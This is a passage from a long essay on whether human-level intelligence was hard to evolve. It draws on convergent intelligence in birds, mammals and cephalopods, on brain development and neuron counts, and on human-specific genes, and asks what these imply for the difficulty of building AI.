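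Mills and colleagues want researchers to test their rival account by establishing what each kind of organism needed and when the Earth first provided it. A short delay before the organism appeared would support their account, and a long one would suggest that something besides the environment was holding evolution back. The evidence on animals is still unclear. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appear as fossils, while by others, oxygen reached the necessary level only shortly before.

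Telescopes may eventually provide a larger sample by measuring the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets should have oxygen, especially the older ones, but if oxygen-producing bacteria were a hard step, almost none should. Finding oxygen on many planets would still not show how often animals become intelligent, and astronomers would need to detect technology to learn that. Finding technology on several planets would be excellent evidence that human-level intelligence is not very hard to evolve. Continuing to find none would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that civilizations seldom arise, that they do not last, or that nobody has searched enough of the sky.

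## How often intelligence evolved in other animals, and why human-level intelligence appeared once

Because of the observation selection effect, we were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, but we were not bound to find it in crows or octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore use convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, to judge how hard the steps toward intelligence in animals were.

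The selection effect still hides luck that all animals shared. They live on the same planet and descend from a distant common ancestor, so an unusually favourable climate or an unusually good early nerve cell would have helped crows as much as apes.

### Five groups of clever animals

Mussini's *Children of time* (2023) used fossil skulls and comparisons between living species to estimate when clever animals acquired their large brains and complex behaviour. The right-hand column below gives those estimates. The ancestral dates are from Shulman and Bostrom, except the one for whales and dolphins, which is from Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007).

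| Group | Last common ancestor with humans | When large brains or complex behaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Probably within the last 15 million years |
| Parrots | About 300 million years ago | 30 to 40 million years ago |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | From about 30 million years ago |
| Whales and dolphins | About 85 million years ago | About 35 million years ago, with a further increase in dolphins 15 to 20 million years ago |
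| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | At least 560 million years ago | Uncertain, but probably within the last 100 million years |

The best-known crow is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) offered Betty and a male a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube, along with a hooked wire and a straight one. When the male took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. The researchers then supplied only straight wire, and she made and used a hook in nine out of ten valid trials without training. Rutz and colleagues later reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016) that wild New Caledonian crows bend plant stems when they make tools, which makes Betty's result look less remarkable. She may have applied a habit of her species to a new material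 without working out that she needed a hook.

Ravens do not normally use tools in the wild, so the same explanation is less likely for them. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five hand-raised ravens to open a puzzle box with a particular stone. The researchers took the box away, let each bird choose one object from a tray, and brought the box back later. The birds picked the stone and used it in more than three-quarters of trials, and they also did well in tests with delays of up to 17 hours. The researchers concluded that ravens can plan for the future about as well as apes.

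Critics suspect that the birds had learned to like the stone because it had brought them food many times during training. Johan Lind tested this idea in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) with a simple program that learns from rewards and lets objects acquire value by association. The program reproduced the main results for ravens and apes without representing the future. Boeckle and colleagues (2020) then ran a harder test on New Caledonian crows. A crow saw one of two devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The tools for both devices had been useful before, so a general liking for tools could not explain a correct choice. The crows tended to choose the right tool for the device they had seen, though the experiment involved only a few birds.

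The strongest evidence for parrots comes from the kea of New Zealand. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) taught six captive kea that they could trade black tokens, but not orange ones, for food. An experimenter then took a token from each of two transparent jars, hid one in each hand, and let the bird pick a hand. The kea preferred the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars held the same number of black ones. They also took into account a barrier that kept the experimenter from reaching part of a jar, and which colour an experimenter seemed to favour. Great apes pass similar tests. But six trained birds are a very small sample, and the experiment doesn't show what kea use this ability for in the wild. Mussini also mentions wild Goffin's cockatoos that make several different wooden tools and use them in turn on the same fruit. The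 researchers who discovered this saw only two birds do it repeatedly.

Plotnik and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of Asian elephants a table of food that they could pull within reach only if both pulled on the ends of one rope at once. When the researchers released one elephant early, it learned to wait up to 45 seconds for its partner. It also tended to give up if the partner could not reach the other end. One young elephant instead stood on her end of the rope while her partner did the pulling. The waiting and giving up suggest that elephants understand something about cooperation, but they could also have learned a rule such as "pull when another elephant is beside you".

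Louis Herman and colleagues (1984) taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of computer-generated sounds. The dolphins followed many new instructions, including ones where word order determined which object they should take to which. Ronald Schusterman and Robert Gisiner later trained sea lions to do much the same, and argued that both species could do this by learning rules for responding to each type of sign, without needing grammar.

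Many people also credit dolphins with great intelligence because their brains are large for their bodies. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. An average mammal scores 1, while some dolphins score between 4 and 5, more than any primate except humans and their extinct relatives. *Implications of Brain Evolution* (2022), which compares 58 species of whales and dolphins with 76 primates, suggests that dolphins' high relative brain size may be partly an artefact of the way brains scale with bodies, and that absolute brain size could be a better guide. But elephants and many whales have much larger brains than humans, so absolute size doesn't rank species by their achievements either.

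Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, are the most valuable case because they are so distantly related to us. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) let six cuttlefish choose between eating a piece of prawn immediately and waiting for a door to open so they could eat a live shrimp, which they preferred. The cuttlefish waited between 50 and 130 seconds for the shrimp. Those that waited longer also learned faster in a separate test where the researchers switched which of two markers led to food. Their patience resembles the self-control of some large-brained vertebrates, but cuttlefish spend much of their lives still and camouflaged, so it may be a special adaptation for hiding and ambush.

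Nearly all these experiments used a handful of trained animals, and a sceptic can explain most of the results by ordinary learning from reward. This is a serious problem for the claim that ravens think like people, but less so for the evolutionary argument. Sutton, for example, argues that learning from reward is the core of intelligence. If such learning can produce a raven's behaviour, its repeated success in unrelated animals would fit his view.

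### How bird and mammal brains develop

Similar behaviour could still depend on machinery inherited from a common ancestor. This is a particular worry with birds, because their ancestors and ours shared some 200 million years of vertebrate brain evolution before the two lineages separated.

Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a sheet of cells arranged in six layers. Birds instead use clusters of cells within the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, from which the mammalian neocortex also develops. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections and found that signals from the eyes and ears pass through similar stations in both groups. He proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the same circuit, though its cells are arranged differently in each. Luis Puelles, who studied embryos, later pointed out that a large part of the bird pallium grows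 from a region that produces quite different structures in mammals. On his view, the similar adult circuits must have evolved separately.

Three papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 examined this disagreement cell by cell. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues marked neurons as they formed in chick, mouse and gecko embryos to trace when and where each part of the circuit arose. They also measured which genes the cells used. The corresponding parts formed at different times and in different regions in the three animals. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved their advanced sensory circuits separately.

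Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. All of these animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, and the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged much more. The team also found that two regions of the chicken's brain start from different places but come to use similar genes late in development, so a cell's origin doesn't fix what it becomes.

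Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the patterns typical of each cell type in enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. Their results are more compatible with common inheritance. Neurons in the mesopallium, part of the bird pallium, had patterns very like those of neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

The papers suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same kinds of cell but built their more advanced circuits separately. This supports Moravec's 1976 decision to count birds as an independent case, but only in part, because both groups started with a forebrain and those shared cells. Different origins in the embryo also don't completely rule out an inherited circuit, since a body part can keep the same ancestry while the way it develops changes. Moreover, the researchers studied chickens and sensory circuits,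 not whatever allows a crow to choose a tool for later use.

### What the animals may have in common

The comparison with octopuses goes back much further, to an ancestor shared with vertebrates that, according to Mussini, probably had no brain. If so, the brains of octopuses and crows evolved separately, which is strong evidence against a hard step between the earliest nervous systems and animals like these. Shulman draws the same conclusion in his slides, but adds that the animals' nervous systems share an ancient origin.

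The hard part may therefore have been evolving neurons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every clever animal has them, and that if neurons evolved only once, they could have been arbitrarily unlikely. This would matter to engineers if the simplified neurons in computer models lack something important. Some biologists, notably Leonid Moroz, think that comb jellies, a group of transparent sea animals, evolved neurons independently. Others disagree, but if Moroz is right, neurons were not so improbable.

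Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the ancestor of octopuses and humans may also have had some obscure mechanism that was very unlikely to evolve but essential for every clever animal that came later. Eyes are a similar case. They evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes help to control their growth, because the common ancestor already had both. Nobody has identified such a mechanism for intelligence, but biologists understand so little about what makes a brain clever that this is only weak evidence against one.

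The methods that these animals' brains use may also work well up to the level of a crow and no further, just as a chess program beats every human at chess but can't be extended to do much else. If so, their repeated evolution is little evidence of how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve. Crows and octopuses handle a wide enough range of problems that the comparison with chess seems harsh, but nobody has been able to test what a crow could do with a brain ten times larger.

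The dates in the table suggest another possible connection between these cases, the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Relative brain size seems to have changed little through most of that age. Even the troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs with the largest relative brains of any dinosaurs, were about level with today's ostriches and chickens. Within a few tens of millions of years after the impact, several groups of mammals and birds had much larger brains. If large dinosaurs had kept more intelligent animals from evolving, then elephants, ravens and humans all owe their brains to the same accident and should not count as three independent pieces of evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

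Mussini gives reasons to doubt that one event explains so much. Mammals' bodies grew soon after the asteroid, but their brains did not start to catch up for about ten million years. The increases in brain size in elephants, dolphins and crows came later still, and at different times. There is also no obvious reason why the death of land dinosaurs should have made octopuses cleverer. Even if the asteroid was necessary, luck with geology and meteors probably doesn't correspond to any difficult engineering problem for AI developers, as Shulman and Bostrom remark.

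*The Role of Carbon Dioxide in the Evolution of Intelligence* (Bardi, 2025), a speculative preprint, proposes a common cause in the atmosphere. It suggests that low carbon dioxide levels over the past 50 million years made it easier for bodies to clear the gas produced by large, energy-hungry brains. Mussini rejects the related idea that global cooling allowed large brains to evolve, because parrots probably became intelligent before the main cooling and in the tropics, and cephalopods do not regulate their temperature as birds and mammals do.

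Mussini prefers a statistical explanation. Suppose intelligence drifts up or down at random in each lineage. It can't fall below zero, but it has no fixed upper limit, so the cleverest species will tend to become cleverer over time even if selection doesn't generally favour intelligence. If the number of lineages is also growing, extreme cases will appear faster and faster. This explanation requires the number of species to have grown roughly exponentially. Some palaeontologists think it levelled off, and Mussini accepts that if it did, the recent burst of clever animals would need a special cause.

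Whatever the cause, these dates help show when the wait for the human step began. If the step required a brain like that of a dolphin or an ape, and such brains have existed for only about 35 million years, the wait was short. In Carter's model with five hard steps, only about 3% of successful planets would complete a hard step that quickly. This argument's weak point is that it uses brain size to measure ability, which is especially a problem for octopuses because their soft brains leave no fossils.

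### Does evolution tend towards intelligence?

Lineweaver, an astronomer at the Australian National University, accepts that several animals evolved large brains but denies that this makes human-level intelligence likely. He calls the opposing view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes learn to talk once human civilization has collapsed. The hypothesis assumes that there is a niche for human-like intelligence and that other species would evolve to fill it if humans were absent.

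Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for alien civilizations in 1960, held something close to this view. He told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily more capable in all varieties of animals, and that mass extinctions may even have helped. Lineweaver replies that Drake was misled by looking at the trait in which humans are extreme. To illustrate, he traces a "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length, back through the ancestors of elephants. Noses get longer towards the present, so evolution would seem to aim at trunks. But the lineages that split off along the way mostly kept noses of about the same size, just as most lineages that split from ours kept brains of about the same relative size.

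This is a good answer to Drake, but the evolutionary argument doesn't need a general trend. Human-level intelligence could be easy to evolve even if most species stayed as they are, provided that a few lineages in each period moved towards it. Lineweaver acknowledges that birds, dolphins and some other mammals did increase their relative brain size after their lineages split from ours.

Lineweaver objects that these cases were not really independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately, he says, shared a single history for some 3.5 billion years before their lineages split about 500 million years ago. They have therefore evolved independently for only about 12% of their history, and they inherited the same proteins, the same ways of controlling genes and often the same basic head. Dolphins and humans share even more. He compares this common inheritance to a set of switches that evolution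 could flip in either lineage. Life on another planet would not have those switches, so we cannot assume that it would produce large brains.

The 12% figure means less than it seems to, because most of the shared 3.5 billion years passed before there were any brains, and octopuses and crows evolved theirs after their lineages split. Lineweaver is still right that convergence on Earth can't show how often life elsewhere evolves even a worm with nerves. But an AI developer, unlike an astronomer, wants to know whether the steps after neurons were hard, and octopuses are quite informative about those steps.

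Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. His book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003) gives many examples of convergence, such as the sabre-toothed predators that evolved among both marsupials and placentals, and flight, which evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He concludes that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same limited set of workable solutions, so once animals exist, something like a human is almost bound to appear eventually. He doesn't expect many civilizations, however, because he thinks life itself may hardly ever begin.

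Conway Morris and Lineweaver disagree about whether human-level intelligence is the kind of trait that evolves repeatedly, like flight, or only once, like the elephant's trunk. Conway Morris can show that most of its components evolved many times. Mussini counts at least eight groups in which social, tool-using intelligence evolved separately in the last 100 million years: cephalopods, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Lineweaver can answer that only one of these groups, the apes, produced a species that builds radio telescopes. A list of convergent traits doesn't show whether the full combination was easy to evolve, because biologists chose those traits for having evolved more than once.

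### Why only once?

The simplest explanation is that the human step was improbable. Perhaps it needed several genetic changes that were useless until all were present, or a type of brain that apes happened to have and other clever animals lacked. If so, animals with good hands, rich social lives and plenty of time should still fail to reach human-level intelligence. New World monkeys reached South America more than 36 million years ago, and capuchins, which belong to this group, use stone tools, live in groups and learn from each other, but have not reached human-level intelligence. Our own ancestors had not reached it for most of that period either, so capuchins may just need more time.

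Another explanation is that the drawbacks of a larger brain usually outweigh its benefits. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) measured such drawbacks by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the two groups differed by about 9% in relative brain size. The larger-brained females did better in a test of telling quantities apart, but larger-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Mery and Kawecki (2003) bred fruit flies to learn better, and the larvae of these flies competed less well when food was scarce. In both experiments, artificial selection improved the animals' abilities quickly, which suggests that in the wild these drawbacks, rather than a lack of useful mutations, were limiting improvement.

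Different animals face different obstacles. A heavy brain is a burden to a flying bird. Dolphins have no hands and can't make fire under water. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, and Carl Shulman argue more generally that few niches favour ever more learning. If an animal's surroundings stay the same, it does better to inherit the right behaviour than to spend years learning it. If they change too fast, what it learns soon becomes useless. Extra learning is also wasted on an animal that predators will probably eat before it can use the knowledge. Natural selection can't favour a brain for benefits that would come a million years later, so a lineage's intelligence will stop increasing wherever the next small increase would do more harm than good.

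This explanation predicts that intelligence should level off at different points in different clever lineages, depending on how they live, and that brains should grow again when circumstances change. Both seem to be true, but the explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Some cases also fit it poorly. Large flightless birds such as the moa no longer had to stay light enough to fly, yet they did not become especially intelligent. Other apes have hands and long childhoods but did not evolve human-level intelligence. The niche that favored intelligence in our ancestors must have been narrower than a list of useful traits suggests, and may have depended on [what they could learn from one another](#).

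If human-level intelligence is rare in nature because of its drawbacks for animals, it might not require a very difficult design. That would be good news for engineers, who do not face the same drawbacks.

A third possibility is pre-emption, in which the first lineage to gain a trait takes the niche and keeps others from gaining it. Humans have spread to every continent, wiped out many large animals and taken over much of the land. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if this is normal, evolved civilizations will mostly find themselves alone even if human-level intelligence is easy to evolve. Pre-emption could also explain why dolphins didn't evolve human-level intelligence in the millions of years before humans existed. If they or some other animals had, they might have kept us from evolving, and they would now be asking why no other species had done the same.

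Pre-emption also predicts that close competitors will disappear when the winner spreads. Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago, soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived in their territory, although researchers still debate the cause. The pre-emption explanation would fail if most intelligent species could not affect the world much. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely because most clever animals, apart from whales and dolphins, have a body part that can handle tools.

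The remaining possibility is that human-level intelligence evolved before and the evidence is gone. Mills and colleagues cite a warning by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that a trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) looked for signs of this by comparing 23 innovations that biologists usually regard as unique with 55 that evolved more than once. According to Live Science, most of the supposedly unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones came much later. We should expect this pattern if evidence of repeated evolution is lost over time, because older evidence has had longer to disappear.

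The exception was human language, which is unique and very recent, so lost evidence is a poor explanation for the case that matters most here. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that Vermeij still included language among the good ideas that would evolve again, in a somewhat different form. He may be right, but the pattern in his dates doesn't particularly support that claim.

The fossil record also makes an earlier civilization unlikely. It misses most species but preserves larger groups fairly well, and Mussini argues that a species able to build a civilization should have had relatives with unusually large brains. No known group looks like a good candidate before the many clever animals that evolved recently. The most impressive early relative of mammals was *Kawingasaurus*, a small burrowing animal that lived about 255 million years ago. Its EQ was three times that of its relatives,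 but only 0.52, about half the average for living mammals.

### How little one success can decide

A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the fact that no second lineage reached human-level intelligence. We exclude the apes from Mussini's eight lineages, because our own lineage had to succeed for us to be asking. If each of the other seven had a chance p of reaching human-level intelligence by now, and if those chances were independent and no lineage blocked another, the probability that all seven failed is (1 − p)<sup>7</sup>.

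| Chance for each lineage so far | Probability that all seven fail | How much better a one-in-a-million chance predicts this |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Almost 100% | — |
| 1% | 93% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 8% | 12 times |
| 50% | 0.8% | 128 times |

The failures are strong evidence that clever animals do not usually become human-like within the time they have had so far, but they do little to show which of the smaller chances is correct. Someone who starts with even odds between a chance of one in a million and a chance of 10% should end up only about 68% confident in one in a million, even though the two chances differ by a factor of 100,000.

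If each of these lineages had a 10% chance of reaching human-level intelligence so far, the step would not be hard in Carter's sense. Most of them have been clever for a few tens of millions of years at most. A lineage with a 10% chance in 20 million years has a 65% chance in 200 million years and a 99.5% chance in a billion, if the chance per year stays constant. On these assumptions, human-level intelligence would be almost certain to evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable, but there would still be about an even chance that no other species would have reached it yet.

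The assumptions mostly make the failures look more informative than they are. If the seven lineages faced the same obstacle, such as the large amount of energy brains need, they are not seven independent trials. If the first species to succeed always blocks the rest, every civilization will find itself alone, and the differences in the table disappear. Counting more lineages would make the failures more informative. If 70 groups of animals were close enough to count and each had a 10% chance, the probability that all 70 failed would be about 0.06%, which would nearly rule out a 10% chance for each. But most of those groups would have to be less capable than crows or elephants, so their failure would be less surprising.

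A second success would have been far more informative. The probability that exactly one of the seven other lineages would also develop science is about 53,000 times higher if each had a 10% chance of doing so than if each had a one-in-a-million chance.

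## How much the human brain and genome changed

Chimpanzees share an ancestor with humans but have not evolved human-level intelligence, so they are the closest thing to a comparison group. If human brains are mostly larger versions of ape brains, a few changes to how brains grow may have been enough to produce human intelligence. That would make it look easier to evolve than if it had required new circuits that apes lack entirely.

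### Counting neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because neurons differ in size and in how tightly they are packed. Researchers used to estimate the number by counting neurons in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up, which is slow and works badly where density varies. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. In a 2014 interview with the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Herculano-Houzel described it as turning preserved brain tissue into soup (*Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*).

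The researcher grinds the tissue in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly. A dye makes their DNA glow, so the researcher can count the nuclei in a few samples and scale the count up to the total volume. Since nearly every brain cell has one nucleus, this gives the number of cells. An antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what share of the cells are neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applied the method to eight species of carnivore, notes that the method's results match those of careful counts from brain slices.

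Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells*, studied the brains of four men and found an average of about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. That is close to the roughly 93 billion neurons expected in a typical primate brain of the same weight. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, therefore called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

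Primates gain more neurons from a larger brain than rodents do. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*, found that a primate brain 11 times larger has about 10 times as many neurons. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain must be about 35 times larger to have 10 times as many neurons. If that pattern held, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would have a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

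In the table, the chimpanzee's total is estimated from its brain size, and its cortical figure is double a count from one half of one brain. The bird figures come from a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, and their last column covers the pallium instead of the cortex.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
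| Chimpanzee | About 0.4 kg | About 28 billion | About 7 billion |
| African elephant | About 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

These neuron counts explain some puzzles that brain weight does not. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is four times as heavy. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The paper suggests that this may be linked to the elephant's special needs for sensing and moving, and the trunk is an obvious candidate for the source of those needs.

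But ranking species by cortical neurons also has problems. In 2014 a Danish-led team used slice counting to estimate that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number in the table. Human counts are uncertain too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that existing data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the cortex with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others. That is nearly the ratio between the average human and the chimpanzee in the table, yet the people with fewer neurons did not have intelligence midway between a human's and an ape's. Part of this variation may be measurement error, but if much of it is real, the number of cortical neurons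 alone cannot explain the step from ape to human intelligence.

### Wiring, timing and cell types

The isotropic fractionator destroys the tissue, so it cannot show how neurons connect. In the 2005 feature article *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway argues that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as its size. Brain scans support him to some extent. In 2019 Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues compared the long-distance brain connections of 57 people and 20 chimpanzees. The connections they detected only in humans mostly joined regions that combine information from several senses, and included pathways involved in language. Scans can miss thin bundles of fibres, though, so a connection that appears only in human scans may be a much stronger version of one that chimpanzees also have.

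Enlargement itself causes some rewiring. The neurobiologist Jon Kaas explains in the same feature that connections have to be reorganised as brains get larger, because if every neuron kept links to the same fraction of the others, the wiring would soon take up most of the space. Larger brains therefore tend to divide into more specialised regions, so a human brain should differ from a chimpanzee's in layout even if selection had favoured only size.

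Human brains also develop more slowly. Daniel Miller and colleagues reported in 2012 that chimpanzees finish coating the nerve fibres of their cortex with myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals, at around sexual maturity, while in humans the process continues beyond adolescence. Slower development gives experience more time to shape the brain, which would matter a great deal to an animal that learns most of its skills from others.

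The case for new kinds of cell is weaker. The 2005 feature reported that von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells in areas involved in quick decisions, occur only in apes and humans. Researchers have since found them in whales, elephants and macaques. In 2022 Shaojie Ma and colleagues measured gene activity in over 600,000 cell nuclei from the prefrontal cortex of humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. The team identified 114 cell types, and all four species shared 109 of them. The only type unique to humans was a kind of microglia, which are immune cells. But the shared types differed between species in which genes they used. For example, some human interneurons make an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, whereas the corresponding chimpanzee cells make a different signalling molecule.

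These studies describe the human brain as an ape brain with more neurons, altered connections and slower development. They do not show which of these changes made science possible, and a small change in connections could matter more than billions of extra neurons.

### A difference of degree or of kind

In *Darwin's mistake*, the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) use behavioural evidence to reject Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look different. Penn and his colleagues think human language, tool use and understanding of other minds all involve this ability, and that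 neither language nor culture alone can explain it.

Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without understanding "same" or "different".

A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues gives them good support. Two baboons and two people learned a version of the test with displays of 16 icons, which were either all alike or all different, and both species also succeeded with new icons. When the researchers cut the sample display to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" but fell to chance on "different". This is what one would expect if the baboons were judging variety, because sixteen different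 icons look extremely varied, while two look only slightly more varied than an identical pair.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute human abilities in relational reasoning, language and social reasoning to a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They think no special ability for any of these had to evolve. They predict that animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that humans will outperform them even on very simple tasks, and that a modest increase in capacity can produce new kinds of thought.

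For the second prediction, they cite experiments where an animal must find the odd one out among three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. Humans are very unlikely to have evolved an instinct for this particular task, so this looks like a general advantage in learning. But the children also had years of experience with language and games, and Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that instruction accounts for part of the gap.

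The paper's third prediction depends on the fact that some patterns show only in longer sequences. For example, nobody can tell that a sequence repeats in pairs until it reaches ABAB. The paper compares short sequences with the shortest computer programs that would generate them. For sequences below about four or five items, the program was no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Above that length, some programs were shorter, which means there was a rule to find. An analogy also involves at least four things, as in "bird is to nest as dog is to doghouse". An animal that can hold only three items in mind would therefore miss whole classes of rules that a slightly larger memory would make available.

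It is less clear whether apes fall below this threshold. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, but they fell behind at six. If they can hold five items, the limit of four does not explain why they struggle with analogies. However, in a card game that involved finding matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques kept track of fewer than four cards, while people kept track of twelve, so chimpanzees' capacity seems to depend heavily on the task.

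Some results help separate the two theories. The baboon experiment favours Penn's theory, because a brain short of capacity should find two icons easier than sixteen. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that baboons judge variety precisely because comparing relations is too demanding for them. Their theory has better support from a bonobo that grew up with spoken English and a keyboard of symbols. It could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", which requires attention to the role each thing plays, not just the things themselves. But it struggled with requests to fetch two items at once, which looks like a limit on how much it could hold in mind.

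If capacity is the obstacle, giving apes less to keep in mind should help them too, and giving people more should make them reason more like apes. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, and adults doing a memory task at the same time rely more on superficial resemblance. Neither result is decisive, partly because a token may turn an abstract relation into an object that a chimpanzee can match by sight. A better test would use new relations that don't differ in variety or appearance, and gradually increase the number of items. A gradual decline in apes' performance would suggest that their capacity is limited, while failure even with the fewest items would suggest that they lack the ability.

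Even if human and animal minds differ in kind, that would not show that the difference was hard to evolve. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, replies that the gap looks sharp because the species in between are extinct. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, agrees that animals cannot reason with relations as people do, but asks whether external symbol systems, such as language, create the difference. Penn and his co-authors accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and want an explanation of how the ability they propose could have developed from an ape's.

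### Genes that enlarge and slow the brain

Nearly all neurons in the cortex come from dividing cells in the fetus called progenitors. If every progenitor divided into two once more before producing neurons, the cortex would have about twice as many neurons. A small change in timing can therefore have a large effect, and several genes found only in humans appear to work this way.

ARHGAP11B began as an incomplete copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues in Wieland Huttner's Dresden laboratory put it into the brains of mouse embryos. The number of progenitor cells rose, and in about half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. The same laboratory later found that ferrets given the gene produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues created marmoset fetuses that carried the gene with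 its human control sequence, and their cortex was larger and more folded than usual. The researchers ended the pregnancies at about 100 days because they could not predict how the animals would behave.

Jan Fischer and colleagues made a comparison closer to our own ancestors by using organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They reported in 2022 that adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids roughly doubled the number of the relevant progenitors, and that blocking it in human organoids reduced them to about the chimpanzee level. Florio had also shown that the gene's effect depends on a change to a single letter of its DNA. Without that change, the copied gene did not increase the number of progenitors in mice.

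NOTCH2NL also arose by duplication. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, humans have three working versions and other apes have only a broken one. Extra NOTCH2NL increased the number of progenitors in mice and in human cells. When researchers removed two of the versions from human organoids, the progenitors turned into neurons too early. Among people who lack the stretch of chromosome containing these genes, 72% have unusually small heads, while among people with an extra copy of the stretch, 42% have unusually large ones. The stretch contains other genes too, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

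SRGAP2C affects connections more than cell numbers. It is a shortened copy of another gene and interferes with the original, which makes the contacts between neurons (synapses) mature. In mice, neurons with SRGAP2C matured more slowly and grew more of the small spines that receive signals. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues found in 2021 that mice with the gene had more long-range connections within the cortex and were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* dates the gene to about 2.4 million years ago and reports that the brains of macaques carrying it also developed more slowly.

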